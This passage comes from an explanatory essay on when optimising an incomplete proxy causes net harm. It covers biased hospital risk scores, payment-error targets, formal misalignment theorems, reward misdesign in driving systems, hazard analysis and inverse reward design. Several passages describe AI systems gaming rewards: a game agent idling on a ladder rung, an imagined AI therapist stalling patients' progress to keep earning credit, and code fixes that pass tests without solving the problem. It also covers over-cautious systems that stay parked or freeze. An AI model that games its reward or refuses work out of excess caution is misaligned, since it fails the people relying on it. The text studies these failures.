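This kind of harm can happen without a savings target or an evasive official. In a 2019 *Science* paper, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and quicker appointments. The program gave each patient a risk score based on past insurance claims. At the hospital they studied, it automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for the extra care, while doctors considered their patients with fairly high scores below that cutoff.

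The program's *label*, the quantity it had learned to predict, was how much the patient would cost in the coming year. It did not use race. Sick people need expensive treatment, but a patient who can't take time off work or doesn't trust doctors costs little while getting sicker. Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

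The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including costs, test results and diagnoses. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so anyone who checked the program only against costs would have found nothing wrong. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

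To estimate how many Black patients missed out, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the program's manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost. In a national set of 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and the new label reduced this excess by 84%.

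The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, and it may still miss people who rarely see a doctor, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Even if the extra care is supposed to save money, total cost is a weak choice of label, because a patient can be expensive for reasons that extra nursing won't change. The researchers also tried predicting only avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and this too selected more Black patients than predicting total cost did.

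### Why governments still need to count errors

States should keep measuring payment errors. In June 2026, USDA estimated improper SNAP payments for the previous fiscal year at $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026). Taxpayers are entitled to know where that money went, and a state that pays none of the cost of its errors has less reason to be careful. The House Agriculture Committee made this case for the new law in *Holding States Accountable*.

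Overpayment hurts claimants as well. The law requires states to recover the excess, even when an official made the mistake and the family has already spent the money. A state that gets the amount right at the start spares the family that debt. The error rate also includes underpayments, so states have a reason to find families who receive too little.

Adding wrongful refusals to the error rate at their dollar value would correct the omission. In the invented state, driving away all 20,000 households with changeable incomes withholds $6 million a month. Counting that sum as an error would raise the rate from 5% to 24% (7.2 ÷ 30), and hiring staff would then be the only option in the table that avoids the bill.

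Measuring those refusals properly would be expensive because reviewers would have to establish the income of families who no longer have a reason to cooperate. A cheaper companion measure would be the share of refused households that reapply and get benefits within, say, three months, since the state already has both dates on file. Some of these households will have become poorer since the refusal, but many will have been eligible all along. The measure would still miss people like Garcia for as long as they can't complete an application.

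## When does pursuing an incomplete measure do net harm?

Every proxy in the cases so far left out something people value. England's four-hour target still saved lives, but patients lost their sight because of the eye hospital's waiting-time target. An incomplete proxy therefore doesn't always lead to proxy failure, and researchers in several fields have tried to work out when it does.

### A model with limited resources

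*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the most exact answer. It models the world as a list of numbers, one for each *attribute* that people value, such as safety, mobility or clean air. *True utility*, a single number for how good the whole list is, represents the true objective. More of any attribute raises true utility but uses more of a fixed supply of resources. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

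People can't write down everything they value, so they give an optimiser a proxy that includes only some of the attributes they care about. The proxy rises as any of these attributes increases. The optimiser gradually changes the world to push the proxy towards the highest level it can reach, always staying within the cost limit. Utility, cost and the proxy are all continuous, so they never jump when the attributes change slightly.

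If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

### Safety and mobility

Suppose a world has only two attributes, safety s and mobility m, which share a fixed budget, s + m = 10. True utility is ln s + ln m, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of an attribute therefore adds less utility than the one before, and utility falls without limit as either attribute approaches zero. The proxy is s alone.

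| Safety (the proxy) | Mobility | True utility | Value of a little more safety, per unit | Value of a little more mobility, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

Starting from s = 2, utility rises until s = 5, which is the best possible state. By s = 8 the whole gain has gone, although safety is four times what it was at the start. As mobility approaches zero, utility falls without limit. (Zero utility has no special meaning here, and only the comparisons matter.)

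Anyone who evaluated the optimiser's work at s = 5 would have seen only improvement, so early improvement is no evidence that it is safe to continue. The utility gains shrank from 0.27 for the first unit of safety to 0.13 and then 0.04, which could have served as a warning. But the proxy rose by exactly one each time, so only someone who measured utility would have noticed, and people use proxies because utility is hard to measure.

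### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows how general this pattern is. It depends on a condition called *compactness*. For every level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and within the cost limit, ignoring the floors, must include its own boundary and not extend forever in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it unaffordable or bad.

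The theorem covers continuous proxies that rise with each attribute they count but leave out at least one. According to the theorem, compactness holds if and only if the following is true. For every such proxy, every attribute it leaves out and every level of utility, however low, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute's floor is below it, maximising the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or lower. Utility stays there if the proxy settles at its maximum, but may recover in between if the proxy only keeps returning towards its maximum.

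The safety and mobility example fits these assumptions if we measure both attributes on a logarithmic scale, so that the value for mobility falls without limit as mobility approaches zero.

The proof is easiest to follow with a particular level of utility, say 2. Compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states with a utility of at least 2 has the highest proxy. In the example, that state is s ≈ 9.20, which leaves mobility at about 0.80. The optimiser can still trade a little more mobility for safety. This raises the proxy above that of every feasible state with a utility of at least 2, so the new state's utility must be below 2. An optimiser that keeps pushing the proxy towards its maximum eventually passes 9.20 for good, and utility then stays below 2. This requires only that mobility can fall below 0.80, which is why the theorem needs a low enough floor. The same argument works for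 any other level of utility.

Choosing different attributes to measure may not help. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a website whose designers value four things equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Users' limited attention forces trade-offs between them. Utility ends up lower than it started, whichever two of the four the proxy counts.

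Each feature of the safety and mobility example depends on a different assumption:

- The conflict between safety and mobility comes from the budget. If better engineering raised the budget from 10 to 12, safety could rise from 2 to 4 with no loss of mobility, and utility would reach 3.47. An optimiser that never stopped would still go on to spend the mobility.
- The early improvement comes from starting with little safety. From s = 7, utility would fall from the first step.
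- The turning point comes from diminishing returns. If utility were simply s + m, it would stay at 10 throughout, and pursuing safety alone would do no harm.
- The unlimited fall comes from the logarithms and the lack of a floor. With square roots in place of logarithms, utility would start at 4.24, peak at 4.47 and end at 3.16. People would still be worse off than at the start, but the loss would have a limit.

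### Limiting the changes or updating the proxy

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to forbid the optimiser to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. Every gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. In the example, this rule also prevents all progress, because the optimiser can raise safety only by reducing mobility. The rule helps when part of the budget is unspent. From s = 2 and m = 5, the optimiser could raise safety to 5 without changing mobility, which would raise utility from 2.30 to 3.22. In practice, it is hard to forbid changes to attributes that nobody has listed.

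The other remedy is to review the results at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the optimiser off. Reviews alone cannot guarantee against a loss, because a wasteful optimiser could destroy an enormous amount of mobility for a tiny gain in safety between two reviews. The only sure way to avoid a loss would be to switch the optimiser off immediately.

Reviews do work if we also assume that the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people check, and if people choose the proxy well. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the extra cost. In the example every unit costs the same, so the last two columns of the table show the sensitivities. If the proxy always counts the most sensitive attributes, utility keeps rising until an omitted attribute is as sensitive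 as the counted ones. In the two-attribute case, people would count safety up to s = 5, where the sensitivities are equal, and then stop.

Whether people benefit depends on how much the optimiser can change between reviews. If it adds one unit of safety between reviews, people can stop it at the best point. If it adds seven, it reaches s = 9 by the first review, and people are already worse off than when they started. They could then make mobility the proxy instead, but that works only if lost mobility can be restored. The eye hospital, for example, could reinstate follow-up appointments but could not restore the sight its patients had lost.

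With more attributes, people can combine the two remedies by counting only the most and the least sensitive attributes at each review and holding everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best possible state, but acknowledge that each remedy is hard to put into practice.

### Worse than doing nothing?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), uses the same model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak in one way, because the theorem implies harm only if some floor is low enough. If the law guaranteed a mobility of at least 3, the optimiser would have to stop at s = 7, where utility would be 3.04, higher than at the start.

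In another way, compactness is too strong a condition, because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. A proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get, as in the square-root version of the example.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every best possible state, at least one attribute the proxy leaves out is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best possible state. *Actual Balance*, which is stricter, holds if some attribute the proxy leaves out is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

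The safety and mobility example shows the difference. In each row, the optimiser starts from s = 2 and continues until mobility reaches its floor.

| Lowest possible mobility | Final safety | Final utility | Change from the start | Shortfall from the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 | +0.27 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 | −0.58 | 1.02 |
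| 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 | −2.78 | 3.23 |

Minimal Balance holds when the floor is below 5, and Actual Balance when it is below 2. With a floor between 2 and 5, the proxy is imperfect, but pursuing it is still better than doing nothing. The last column shows how much utility is worth giving up to avoid using a proxy. With a floor of 3, measuring mobility and pursuing utility directly is worthwhile only if it sacrifices less than 0.17 units of utility. With a floor of 1, the limit rises to 1.02 units.

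Actual Balance is the more useful condition for someone setting a target. A council could ask whether its residents would be worse off than today if travel fell to the lowest level that the law and the road system allow. The council needs only to compare the two situations, so it doesn't have to agree on the dollar value of a trip or a life.

But the condition comes close to assuming its own conclusion, since it states that driving a certain attribute to its minimum would be worse than today. The argument depends mostly on the earlier result that an optimiser will drive the attribute that low. No road agency has ever come close to stopping all travel. Neth accepts that these results concern the long run and that, without further assumptions, they can't be used to predict how soon the harm will begin. The model is also designed for proxies that count part of what people value, rather than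 something merely correlated with it.

Neth doubts that people could update the proxy as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest, because they would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity. Anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth's more modest proposal, "chill optimization", is to pursue the best proxy available, stop when things seem to be getting worse overall, and then look for a better one. In the example, this would stop the optimiser soon after s = 5.

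People need to know only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to tell, because the harm may be delayed or something other than the optimiser may have caused it. In Britain, nineteen years passed before a second survey showed how much freedom children had lost.

### Why the failure is often partial

Unlike the model's optimiser, which never stops, people and institutions face resistance. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) compare proxies in government, business, the brain and animal evolution. They argue that using a proxy creates pressure for it to diverge from its goal, and that other forces determine how far it diverges.

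Their opening example is from Hanoi, where in 1902 the French colonial government feared an outbreak of plague and paid for dead rats. As the corpses piled up, officials began to pay one cent per tail instead. Soon people saw live rats without tails, perhaps because the catchers had released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the government ended the scheme, these farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city had more rats than ever.

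According to John and colleagues, the pressure arises when the proxy has consequences for the people or systems subject to it and there are ways to raise it that don't serve the goal. A rat catcher could earn the bounty by killing wild rats or by breeding new ones. The larger the reward, the harder people will look for methods like breeding, which often take fewer resources. John and colleagues suspect such methods are more common in complex systems, but acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this.

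In the safety and mobility example, the optimiser does produce safety, and the harm comes from the mobility it gives up. The Hanoi scheme worked directly against its goal of reducing the number of rats, because rat farming produced more rats along with the tails.

A proxy can stay close to its goal for several reasons. The simplest is a tight causal link between the two, as with the four-hour target, which makes the proxy hard to raise without advancing the goal. Some biologists believe that certain animal signals are similarly reliable because only a healthy animal can produce them.

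Weakening the rewards for meeting an incomplete measure also reduces the harm. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key. In economists' models of pay, the less accurately a measure captures what an employer wants, the less pay should depend on it. This may explain why so many firms pay fixed wages.

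Another force is pressure on whoever sets the proxy. If a sales department rewards staff for the number of calls they make, they may cut calls short to fit in more, even when a longer call would have led to a sale. Revenue then falls, and the managers have to change the measure before the firm goes bankrupt. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be more persistent in institutions that face no such pressure. A state welfare office, for example, doesn't go out of business when it turns away families who qualify.

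José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, a social psychologist, doubts that failing institutions collapse so readily. In a commentary published with the article, he argues that an institution with an abstract goal, such as justice, can survive for centuries on an illusion of success. If he is right, an institution's survival is poor evidence that its measures work.

A proxy can also lose some accuracy and remain useful. If every teacher gives higher marks than before, the marks may still show which students did best. John and colleagues therefore use "failure" as economists do in "market failure", to mean that the proxy has diverged from the goal, not that it has become worthless. A proxy can fail in this sense and still do more good than harm. Net harm is a stricter test, and most of their examples don't show whether the proxy left people worse off than having no proxy at all.

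Bruce Burns, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, makes a stronger objection in another commentary. He argues that a proxy may fail because people's goals conflict, not because the proxy is flawed. Doctors can decide how to treat a heart attack patient by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. This rule is a crude stand-in for a full assessment and is sometimes wrong, but it doesn't get worse with use because doctors and hospitals both want to save lives. If the people of Hanoi had cared as much about having fewer rats as the officials did, counting tails might have worked reasonably well. On this view, bringing people's goals together may be better than searching for a better measure.

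This explains Hanoi well, but proxies can do harm without such a conflict. The American hospitals that chose patients by predicted cost presumably wanted to help the sickest, but they still passed over many sicker Black patients. People who share a goal have no motive to take harmful shortcuts, but they can still miss a harm that nobody is measuring.

Adding measures can help. In a third commentary, the philosophers Heather Browning and Walter Veit describe how animal welfare scientists long relied on signs of stress, such as heart rate and hormone levels. Partly as a result, they overlooked whether animals had pleasant experiences. Browning and Veit recommend a few measures that cover different aspects of welfare. John and colleagues warn that each new measure creates new opportunities for gaming, so both rules and ways around them multiply. Browning and Veit think a careful choice of measures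 can avoid this. Neth adds that even a set of proxies will miss whatever people can't measure.

### Credit for a step towards the goal

A proxy can also go wrong by counting too much. People often reward useful steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that even a small reward for such steps can lead to the worst possible result. They distinguish a state's *reward*, what it is worth in itself, from its *value*, which includes what it is likely to lead to.

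The example has three states, illustrated here with round numbers. An AI system starts in a waiting state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 1-in-100 chance of reaching an intermediate step, where it loses 1 point. It can then move to the goal, where it earns 20 points, before going back to waiting. A full round takes 102 moves on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per move.

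Suppose the designers score the intermediate step at +1 instead of −1 because it leads to the goal. A full round then earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per move. But the system can also stay at the intermediate step and earn 1 point on every move, so the highest-scoring plan is to stay there forever. Under the true score of −1, this plan loses a point on every move, and no other plan does worse.

Marklund and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Researchers trained a system on a reward function learned from human judgements. To finish the level, the system had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands repeatedly. If the therapist earns credit whenever a patient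 resists the urge for a minute, it may keep asking for one minute and never build up to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and the credit would stop.

Net harm is likely when the system can't reach the goal often but can repeat a step that leads to the goal and is worth little or nothing in itself. The formal result covers only the three-state example, and the researchers leave a general theorem to future work. Even so, the example shows that a small error in a proxy can cause a lot of harm.

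### Conditions for net harm

Pursuing an incomplete proxy is more likely to do net harm when:

- raising the proxy uses up something that it leaves out, as closing roads uses up trips;
- people already have little of that thing, so each further loss hurts more;
- no law, physical limit or right of appeal stops the loss before people are worse off than they were at the start;
- the optimiser has a lot to gain from the proxy, and many ways to raise it;
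- the proxy gives credit for a step that the optimiser can repeat without ever reaching the goal;
- the harm is delayed, hard to trace or impossible to reverse.

It is less likely to do net harm when:

- the easiest way to raise the proxy also serves the true objective;
- the people working to the target care about the true objective and can see when it suffers;
- someone reviews the results often enough to change the proxy in time, and has a reason to do so.

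## What can be found by examining the objective before training?

A designer can check for many of these conditions on paper before training anything. This takes little effort and assumes that the optimiser will take the easiest route to a high score.

### The cheapest ways to meet a target

Suppose a city plans to let an AI system run its traffic lights, speed limits and lane closures. In a normal year 100 people die or suffer serious injuries on the city's roads, and the system's target is to cut that to 70. The designer should ask how someone who cared only about the target would meet it. Each method the designer identifies needs an additional measure that would reveal its use.

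| Shortcut | What it could mean in this city | Companion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Hold most traffic lights at red | Journeys completed, and how long they take |
| Shrink the activity | Close the lanes and crossings that cyclists and pedestrians use | Trips by each means of travel and by age group |
| Move harm over the boundary | Send lorries through the next town | Casualties in neighbouring towns |
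| Move harm outside the definition | Create queues that hold up ambulances | Ambulance response times |
| Move harm outside the records | Shift travel to bicycles, since police files usually omit crashes without a motor vehicle | Hospital admissions after cycling accidents |

A good companion measure changes when the optimiser takes the shortcut and stays steady when the roads really become safer. Total traffic often fails this test. Suppose residents make 200 million trips a year, 4 million of them by bicycle, and cyclists account for 30 of the 100 casualties. If the system makes cycling impossible and the cyclists stay at home, it meets its target of 70 casualties while total trips fall by only 2%. Casualties per trip also fall, as deaths per trip did under the walking ban, so that measure misses the shortcut too. The number of cycling trips does reveal it, because it falls to zero.

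The designer should also decide beforehand how large a drop will trigger a review, because it is easy to explain away a bad number once the target has been met. If the companion measure is kept out of the system's score, distorting it does not raise the score. But the optimiser will still let it fall if that helps meet the target, so somebody has to watch the figure and have the authority to step in.

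California already collects one such pair of figures. Companies testing driverless cars must report collisions and *disengagements*, in which the automated system switches off or the safety driver takes over. A company could improve its miles per disengagement by telling safety drivers to intervene less, but its collisions would probably rise. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the two figures together give a somewhat clearer picture than either alone.

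### Asking who could lose

A designer who drives to work may overlook cyclists. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a safety engineering method, therefore begins by consulting other people. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) tells analysts to identify everyone with a stake in the system, find out what each of them values, and list the loss of each of those things as an outcome to prevent. Its examples include both loss of life and loss of transportation.

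In the traffic example, the analysts should talk to cyclists, bus passengers, shopkeepers, ambulance crews and people in the next town. They should also find residents who have already given up some journeys, since traffic counts don't include those journeys. Leveson and Thomas want analysts to document any loss they deliberately exclude, so a city that decides to ignore lost trips would have to record that decision.

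The analysts then name the *hazards*, the system states that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. The *STPA Handbook* has a rule that discourages making roads safe by emptying them. A hazard must be a state to prevent, not one the system must be in to do its job, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, even though flights can end in crashes. By the same rule, "people are cycling" is not a hazard. The analysts have to say what makes cycling dangerous, such as lorries turning across a cycle lane.

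Analysts later examine each command the system can give. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on the method, lists four ways a command can be hazardous. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. For example, if the green signal at a pedestrian crossing comes while cars are still moving, someone may get hurt, and the casualty count will include them. If the signal never comes, people may cross on red or stop walking there, and if they stop walking there, the count may even fall. Going through all four ways makes the analyst consider the missing signal as well as the dangerous one.

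*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends starting the analysis early enough to influence the design, when changes are easier to make. But naming a loss doesn't guarantee that it will become a constraint. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, adapted the method to learned policies and tried it on a simulated delivery drone. They listed "loss of mission objective" among the losses and failure to reach the destination among the hazards. Yet both of their system-level constraints concern the drone's distance from obstacles, and a drone that never took off would satisfy them. Delivery appears only in a separate list of operating requirements. After this first stage, RL-STPA also needs a trained system to test.

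### Imagined drives

A designer can also invent two outcomes, calculate how the reward function scores each, and check whether the better one scores higher. This is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues developed and applied to 19 published studies of driving systems that learn from a reward function. They examined ten of the studies closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details.

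| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the formula reward a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | 9 of 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager's |
| Does it pay for a loophole? | No blatant cases |
| Does it leave out something people want? | No total given |
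| Does it count the same thing twice? | No total given |
| Did the designers adjust it until the system behaved well? | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Is the published description complete? | 1 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, and failing one of the others is a warning that it may be. Designers normally do the fourth check by watching a trained system, though they can guess at loopholes before training.

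For the second check, Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and another that never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second. Nine of the ten studies gave enough information to compute both scores, and in seven of those nine, the crashing car scored higher. Either it had gained more on the way than it lost in the crash, or the parked car had lost even more by standing still.

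The third check is to calculate how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would have favored driving at a crash rate 2,000 times a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply. All nine came from research projects, so the results don't show what companies use in cars on public roads. But the problem was evidently common among specialists, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that designers of driving systems pay too little attention to this stage.

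The first check is whether the objective rewards habits that usually go with good driving. One study penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. Another rewarded staying near the centre of the track, and its designers acknowledged that this kept the cars from taking the best line. Both objectives rewarded a means to good driving, just as the objective of Marklund and colleagues' imaginary system rewarded the intermediate step where it got stuck.

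Imagining outcomes can also reveal flaws in a measure that looks sensible. Suppose a taxi service earns points for the share of each route it completes. One service always drops its passengers halfway. Another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5 points per trip, but most passengers would much rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway to work.

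The *trajectory alignment coefficient*, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), measures how closely a reward function's ranking of outcomes matches a person's. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs of outcomes they rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, if a person ranks arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing, there are three pairs to compare. A reward function that wrongly ranks crashing above staying parked, but gets the other two pairs right, scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Perfect agreement scores 1.

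The coefficient has to be used with care because it weighs every pair equally. A reward function that ranked 99 trivial pairs as people do, but ranked a crash higher in the hundredth, would score 0.98. The coefficient also needs plenty of data. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), a study of a car-racing game, it did not predict which reward functions would succeed until the researchers had collected enough human judgements. Their main experiments gathered only ten per round, for at most four rounds, so it probably helped little there. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), it did help people design reward functions, though participants still revised their designs 40 times.

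Human comparisons can also repair a flawed reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that keeps the designer's reward function and learns a correction to add to it. People compare the behaviour of a system trained on that reward function with the behaviour of a safe but mediocre system. Where the reward function ranks a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the score of the worse behaviour and leaves the better one's unchanged, on the assumption that most bad reward functions score some behaviour too highly. On tests designed to provoke reward hacking, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. The method requires training a system in every round, so it can't replace inspecting the objective beforehand.

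### Parked cars and frozen robots

A formula that gives almost no reward for arriving can pass Knox and colleagues' second and third checks. The car will then stay parked, so a designer also has to check for too much caution.

Suppose a trip earns 1 point, a crash subtracts C points, and a parked car scores 0. If the chance of a crash on each trip is q, driving scores 1 − qC on average, which is better than parking only when q is below 1/C. The table uses a crash chance of 1 in 10,000.

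| Crash penalty C | Average score for driving | Highest crash chance worth accepting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 1 in 100 | Drive |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 | Drive |
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 | Either |
| 20,000 | −1 | 1 in 20,000 | Stay parked |

At C = 100, the system accepts any crash chance below 1 in 100, which on ten-kilometre trips allows about one crash every 1,000 kilometres. At C = 20,000, it does not move at all. Neither value looks absurd in the code, but a minute of calculation by hand reveals both problems.

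One way to choose C is to express everything in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. A trip is worth $12 in the invented town, and the Department of Transportation puts a death at $14.2 million. If one crash in 200 kills someone and the others cost $10,000 each, the average crash costs about $81,000, or 6,700 trips. Driving then scores about 0.33, so the car should go. The result depends on the invented share of fatal crashes, but people can at least argue about that share, whereas they have nothing to check in a penalty picked by trial and error.

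A penalty that suits a finished system may still prevent a system in training from learning. At a penalty of C = 20,000, a car that crashes once in 50,000 trips scores 0.6, so it drives, but a beginner that crashes once in 10,000 trips stays parked and gets no practice. Knox and colleagues take this argument for lenient penalties seriously. They suggest starting with a system that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

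A robot can also stop because it overestimates the danger. In the *freezing robot problem*, a robot moving through a dense crowd concludes that every way forward is unsafe, and either stops or makes needless detours. The penalty may be reasonable while the estimate of q is wrong. With C = 100, a robot that puts the chance of a collision at 1 in 50 calculates a score of −1 for moving, even if the real chance is 1 in 10,000. Inspecting the reward function would not reveal this mistake.

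Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that better forecasts of each person's path don't solve the problem. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, but they usually open one when a robot approaches. A robot that treats their paths as fixed can't account for this. In a campus dining hall, one robot moved so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

*Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) reports 488 runs through real crowds. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, a robot that expected people to cooperate did about as well as one under human remote control. A robot that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so its extra caution did not make it safer. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) later cut freezing by over 80% in difficult scenarios by steering robots away from places where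 they were likely to get stuck. Freezing is more serious for a car than for a robot in a dining hall, as Waymo's stalled cars showed.

### The formula as evidence

All these checks are meant to improve the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead changes how the system interprets it. The system treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind.

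In one example, an engineer named Alice gives a robot a formula that rewards reaching a target quickly and favours dirt paths over grass. She never thinks of lava, so she leaves it out. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive into lava. But Alice chose the formula because it worked on maps without lava. A formula that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so no one can tell from her choice whether she minds lava.

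The method assumes that designers tend to write formulas that work well where they plan to use them. For any candidate true objective,

probability that the designer writes this formula ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how well the resulting behaviour would score on that true objective in the environment the designer had in mind. β represents how good the designer is at writing formulas, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The system then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible true objective is, given the formula the designer wrote. It also adjusts for how well other formulas would have scored, so that an objective doesn't become more probable just because it gives high scores to all behaviour.

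Suppose each square of lava is worth 0 points under one candidate, −10 under another and +10 under a third. The original maps had no lava, so V is the same for all three and they stay equally likely. On a new map, the direct route crosses two squares of lava, and a detour loses 3 points. The direct route is worth 0, −20 or +20, which averages 0, so a robot that maximised the average would drive through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by its worst case. The worst case is −20 for the direct route and −3 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

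The tests used small simulated maps. The original maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the new ones. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still entered lava much less often than a robot that followed the formula literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

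The same reasoning applies to a council that wrote its death-count target when its engineers could only repair roads. The target is good evidence that the council wants fewer deaths from bad surfaces and poor junctions, but no evidence that it would accept closed roads, because nobody was considering closures at the time. A system that reasoned this way would hesitate before closing a road, even though its instructions never mention the value of a trip.

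The main drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also steer around a pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer questions will be essential. In one version, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain, which is sensible beside a lava field but could be dangerous on a motorway. The method also needs the true objective, or something close to it, to be among the candidates it considers. And because the researchers picked the formulas in the experiment or drew them at random, the results don't show how well the assumption fits the mistakes real designers make.

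*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting a designer write a separate formula for each environment. The system then combines the formulas as evidence of what the designer wants. This is easier for the designer and gives better results than writing one formula for all the environments.

### Reward Reports

If designers record why they chose an objective, others can check their reasons later. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) propose a document in which designers state what a system optimises, which alternatives they considered, what they expect to happen, and what evidence would change their minds. The designers keep updating it after release, whereas most other documentation for AI systems describes a dataset or model at one point in time.

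A single description of a system isn't enough, because the system's predictions can change what they are supposed to predict. In Los Gatos, California, navigation software sent drivers along a shortcut that worked for a few cars but not for many, and suburban roads became congested. The record should also state the objective, because the same traffic model will recommend different routes depending on whether it optimises arrival time or fuel use. Gilbert and colleagues provide sample reports for several systems, including Project Flow, which works on traffic control.

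In a report for the invented city, the designers could state that the system minimises deaths and serious injuries, that they rejected casualties per trip as a measure because a cycling ban would improve that figure, and that they will suspend the system if cycling falls by more than 5%. They would add a dated entry for each later change to the objective, with the reason for it.

Outsiders can't inspect an objective without a full description of it, and Knox and colleagues had to obtain missing details by correspondence for nine of the ten studies they examined. Even when something is documented, people can ignore it, as they did the lawyers' advice before Robodebt.

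### Can language models find the loopholes?

A language model can propose far more shortcuts than a committee can. The best evidence that language models can find them comes from programming, where AI systems often learn by fixing faulty software and earn a reward if the fix passes a set of tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write fixes that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each fix to check whether it behaved differently from the correct solution.

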